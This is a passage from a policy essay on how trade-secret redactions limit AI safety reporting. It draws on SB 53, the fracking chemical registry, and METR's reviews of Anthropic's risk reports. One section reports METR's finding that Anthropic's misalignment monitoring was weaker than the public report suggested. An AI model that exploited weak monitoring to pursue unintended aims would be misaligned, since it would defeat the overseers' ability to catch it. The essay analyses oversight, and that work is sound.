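The Illinois auditor sees the unredacted documents, but the developer can insist that the auditor read them on its premises and take no notes. Since the auditor checks compliance with the part of the law that contains the redaction clause, the auditor could report that a redaction wasn't justified. Hattingh doubts that auditors will do this well, because deciding whether something is a trade secret requires evidence and legal argument, and the developer chooses the auditor.

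Under the Illinois law, the developer sends the state the audit report "with appropriate redactions". The law doesn't give officials a right to the unredacted report, but it exempts any unredacted copy in the state's possession from public-records requests, so lawmakers evidently expected that officials might hold one.

### Could the exemption swallow the rule?

Hattingh's main concern is that a developer could follow the redaction rules honestly and still publish a useless document. Besides algorithms and model weights, a trade secret can be a testing method, a research idea or the knowledge that a certain approach doesn't work. Even the fact that a developer has achieved a particular capability can qualify, if the company keeps it secret and would lose an advantage once its rivals knew.

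Suppose a developer's tests show that its new model can do a month of AI research without help. A government would want to know this, but so would a rival, which would learn that the goal is achievable and worth funding. The developer might therefore publish a summary that reads, "We assessed the model's ability to [removed: trade secret] and consider the risk acceptable." This summary could comply with the redaction clause, but nobody could use it to judge the risk.

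Hattingh gives the example of a new safety test that competitors could copy if they knew its basic idea. The developer might legitimately remove the whole description, leaving readers unable to tell whether the test was any good.

Developers may also redact information that is only doubtfully a trade secret. Often nobody knows whether information qualifies until a court decides, and a company has every reason to assume that it does. If no one can contest the company's claim, the information stays redacted.

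Customers will discover much of what a released model can do, which weakens the argument about secret capabilities. A developer can keep an internal model's abilities secret for much longer, but SB 53 doesn't require it to publish test results for a model it never releases. The exemption therefore probably harms safety reports most when developers use it to withhold descriptions of tests and safeguards, which customers can't work out for themselves.

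Hattingh proposes that developers lose the right to redact a trade secret if the public needs the information to understand a catastrophic risk or how the developer manages it. Developers would also have to send their redactions to the attorney general, who could challenge them after hearing the developer's side and considering other ways to disclose the information.

California already excludes certain "health and safety data" from trade secret protection, and federal rules on hazardous chemicals let the government require a company to prove that information is a trade secret. Courts can treat trade secrets as property, so a state that lets AI developers withhold all trade secrets now may find it harder to demand disclosure later.

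### The fracking registry

Oil and gas companies have had a similar exemption for much longer. In fracking, they pump water, sand and chemicals into rock to release oil or gas. After people living near wells asked what the chemicals were, state regulators set up an online registry called FracFocus in 2011, and many states now require companies to report to it. Companies can withhold a chemical's identity if they claim it as a trade secret.

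Konschnik and Dayalu (2016), in *Hydraulic Fracturing Chemicals Reporting*, analysed about 96,000 forms from the registry's first four years and found that companies had withheld the identity of 16.5% of the chemicals they listed. The Environmental Protection Agency had found 11% in forms filed up to early 2013, so withholding seems to have become more common as companies got used to the system.

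Even at the lower rate, more than 70% of the forms in the agency's study had at least one secret ingredient, so someone reading a form usually could not have learned everything that had gone into a nearby well.

These figures don't show how many of the claims were unjustified, because neither study could test them. Konschnik and Dayalu also found that changing the form made a big difference. The usual form listed each product with its ingredients, which gave competitors much of the supplier's recipe. In an alternative format, companies listed all the products in one place and all the chemicals in another. If five of the 40 chemicals in a well come from one supplier's friction reducer, this format lets neighbours see all 40 without showing competitors which five are in that product.

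Companies that used this format withheld about a quarter as much information as those that did not. Some of them may already have been more open, but the format probably explains much of the difference because it removed the best reason for secrecy.

AI developers could often do the same. A report could give the results of a test for hacking skills without explaining how the developer trained the model. Regulators could help by designing a form that separates results and safeguards from methods. This works only when the information regulators need can be separated from the information developers want to protect, and Anthropic's 2026 reports include a case where that was difficult.

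### What Anthropic removed

METR, one of the two groups that investigated the Hugging Face breach, has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports with access to material the public can't see. In October 2025, METR (2025) concluded that Anthropic's redactions to one report were justified on balance.

METR (2026) found in May that the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion. Among other things, METR criticised the sample size and questions of a survey about how staff used the company's models. If Anthropic had removed these details, readers would have had no way to know how weak the survey was.

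On 20 October, METR published a review of the misalignment section of Anthropic's August risk report. Misalignment means a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models weren't yet capable enough to cause such harm, not because of its safeguards or training. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

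A reader of the public report could therefore have correctly concluded that the risk was low but wrongly credited the monitoring. As the models become more capable, the risk may rise sooner than that reader would expect.

#### The November investigation

METR next studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, where they interviewed employees and had access to data on training, computing power and unreleased models. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information and removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful for its conclusions.

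METR, not Anthropic, was publishing the report, so SB 53's redaction clause didn't apply to these cuts. METR had instead negotiated the right to say whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether the findings depended on the redacted material. *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, on uncutnews.ch, reproduces in German a statement from METR that some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing what Anthropic had told it to remove. METR published a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss.

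Readers still learned a lot. The table below combines the findings in Infobae with two accounts of what was missing. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reprints the company's explanation. The other account is *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi.

| Question | What METR could tell the public | What readers couldn't examine |
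|---|---|---|
| How much faster are Anthropic's models improving? | About twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times | Much of the evidence behind METR's overall judgement |
| How much of the speed-up comes from AI? | About 80%, with a lot of uncertainty | Exactly what is driving it |
| Is anything likely to slow it down? | METR saw no evidence of major obstacles in the next 12 months, but wasn't confident | The analysis of possible obstacles |

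The last row is especially frustrating. METR admitted that its understanding of the obstacles had changed several times during the investigation, so other experts might well have reached a different view, but they never got to examine the same evidence.

Readers could also see some of the weakest evidence. In informal polls on Slack, a workplace messaging service, employees estimated that Anthropic's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered this very weak evidence, because people had answered with little effort and a faster employee doesn't make the whole company faster by the same amount. But a figure like 12 is easy to remember, and readers couldn't compare it with most of the better evidence, which they didn't have.

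METR separately compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report, along with other internal data, and found that the public version "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL. Such understatement is worse than an ordinary redaction because it leaves no visible gap to alert readers.

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for AI-accelerated progress that either an observed or an expected speed-up can meet. Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that the company seemed to have already crossed it. On 10 November, in a filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic agreed that it had met the threshold, but said this was because of the speed-up it expected from future models, not one it had observed from current models. Outsiders lacked the evidence to tell whether Cotra's or Anthropic's reading was correct.

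#### Anthropic's reason

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. But he said that what was driving the speed-up was commercially sensitive, and that revealing it could give others "a roadmap" for going faster, which would worsen the risks that worried METR.

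There is a serious argument for withholding details of the speed-up. METR investigated it because it could make dangerous capabilities appear suddenly. Explaining which uses of AI saved the most research time would have best helped the public understand that danger, but it could also have increased the danger by letting other developers copy those uses, including some with weaker safeguards.

Nothing required Anthropic to give METR access. Without the right to redact, Anthropic might have refused, and the public would have learned much less. Outsiders who looked only at Anthropic's released models could have argued that progress hadn't sped up much lately. METR could correct that impression because Anthropic let it publish results for models that nobody outside the company could use.

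The argument is too broad because it could justify removing almost anything informative about AI research. Any account of what works will help someone trying to do the same thing. Anthropic was also about to sell shares, so it had a large commercial interest in keeping its methods secret. Outsiders can't tell how many of the redactions it would have made for safety alone.

The change to the fracking forms wouldn't have solved this. Anthropic and METR did separate the results from the methods, so the public knows about the doubling. But the evidence for why progress had doubled was largely a description of the methods.

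Hattingh's exception might not have helped much either, even if it had applied to METR's report. It would stop a developer from relying on trade secrecy when the public needs the information. But the developer could still redact on public safety grounds, and Anthropic had a good case for doing so. No one had the authority to decide whether each redaction was necessary.

McCandlish mainly gives reasons not to publish. They don't explain why a government shouldn't see the full text. Anthropic had already shown the evidence to METR without making it public. The remaining objection is that officials might leak it or lose it to hackers.

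### How governments keep secrets

Governments already hold many trade secrets. The laws that protect these secrets either prevent the public from demanding their release or punish officials who disclose them.

The state laws exempt both incident reports and summaries of internal risk from public-records laws. In New York, a report remains exempt when the state's AI office passes it to another government body. SB 53 doesn't specifically exempt unredacted frameworks, since it doesn't require anyone to submit them. If California starts collecting them, it should add an exemption.

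The most important federal case is *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). The Argus Leader, a South Dakota newspaper, had asked the Department of Agriculture how much each store in the country received in food stamps. The Freedom of Information Act's exemption for confidential business information was narrower then. When the law required a company to submit information, courts generally protected it only if publishing it was likely to cause substantial competitive harm.

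The Supreme Court dropped that requirement. Information now counts as confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government has promised to do the same. The Court didn't decide whether the promise is necessary, so an agency that wants frank reports should make one in writing.

An agency can now probably keep a failed safety test from a journalist even if the result isn't a trade secret, which it would once have struggled to do. This is a big improvement for AI developers. They therefore have a weaker excuse for withholding the result from a federal agency, but the public is also less likely to see it.

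Under federal law, an official who discloses a trade secret without authority commits a crime punishable by up to a year in prison and must also lose their job. California's *Labor Code section 7873* similarly makes it a misdemeanour for an official or contractor to knowingly disclose an oil refinery's trade secrets to someone not entitled to them. SB 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services to take "all necessary precautions" with reports on internal models and to show them only to staff who need them, but it doesn't make leaking them a crime.

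Criminal penalties can deter officials from selling secrets or taking them to a new employer, but they do little against foreign hackers, as the break-in at CISA's chemical-security system showed. A description of how to speed up AI research would be an even more attractive target than a chemical plant's security plan.

### Who should see the full text?

The most direct remedy is to require companies to give the regulator everything. California does this with hazardous materials. According to Counsel Stack's copy of the statute, a business that considers part of its chemical inventory a trade secret must still give that part to the local agency and state in writing that it believes the information is secret. The agency must then protect the information. The EU's Code of Practice takes much the same approach to model reports.

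A regulator also has to be willing and able to use what it receives. In Wyoming, fracking companies had to tell the state which chemicals they used, but environmental groups sued because they thought officials accepted trade secret claims too easily. California's Office of Emergency Services would need staff who could tell a valuable training method from an ordinary one.

Officials could read the most sensitive passages at the developer's offices without taking copies, as auditors do under the Illinois rules. This would be inconvenient, but it would let a government judge Anthropic's redactions without creating another copy for hackers to steal.

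#### An independent reviewer

An outside group such as METR can often judge the evidence better than a state agency. It can also criticise a company in public more freely than an official bound by confidentiality rules. KSL reports that METR takes no payment from developers for its reviews, though the developers give it free access to their models.

The weakness is that the developer sets the terms. In October, Anthropic announced better terms for a team of six METR employees, who have company hardware, office space and much the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that METR may publish without prior approval, subject to limited redactions of material such as customer data, legally privileged information and some details of model architecture. McCandlish said the November report came from a separate,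 earlier project, so it doesn't show how the new terms will work.

These terms are much narrower than a right to remove anything non-public. But they apply only to Anthropic, which offered them voluntarily and could presumably withdraw them. A law could require access on similar terms and could also let the reviewer show disputed passages to a regulator.

#### Combined figures

A regulator that receives full reports from several developers can publish combined figures without naming them. The states will do this for critical safety incidents and could do the same for research speed-ups or failed safeguards. The public would then learn whether a problem was limited to one company.

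Because there are so few frontier developers, a published average can help a company work out its rivals' figures. Suppose a regulator announces that three companies have sped up their research by an average of 1.8 times. A company that knows its own figure is 2.0 can work out that the other two average 1.7, because (3 × 1.8 − 2.0) ÷ 2 = 1.7. If there were only two companies, it would learn its rival's exact figure. Publishing a broad range, such as 1.5 to 2.5, would be safer and still give the public most of the information it needs.

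#### Penalties for unfounded claims

Fines can discourage developers from calling something a trade secret when they know it isn't. Suppose hiding a bad test result this way is worth $2 million to a developer. If officials check one redaction in ten, the fine must exceed $20 million to make the false claim unprofitable on average. If they read every redaction and can recognise a false claim, a fine of just over $2 million is enough. California's maximum of $1 million is too low in either case, but the example shows how much more a fine deters when officials have the full text.

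Fines for improper redactions should apply only to trade-secret claims with no reasonable basis, because honest lawyers often disagree about what counts as a trade secret. A heavy fine for every mistake would also push developers to omit information instead of redacting it, which is worse because the public wouldn't know that anything was missing. SB 53 requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" testing, so a company could write one vague sentence and have nothing to redact. To prevent this, officials need the power to ask about omissions as well as redactions.
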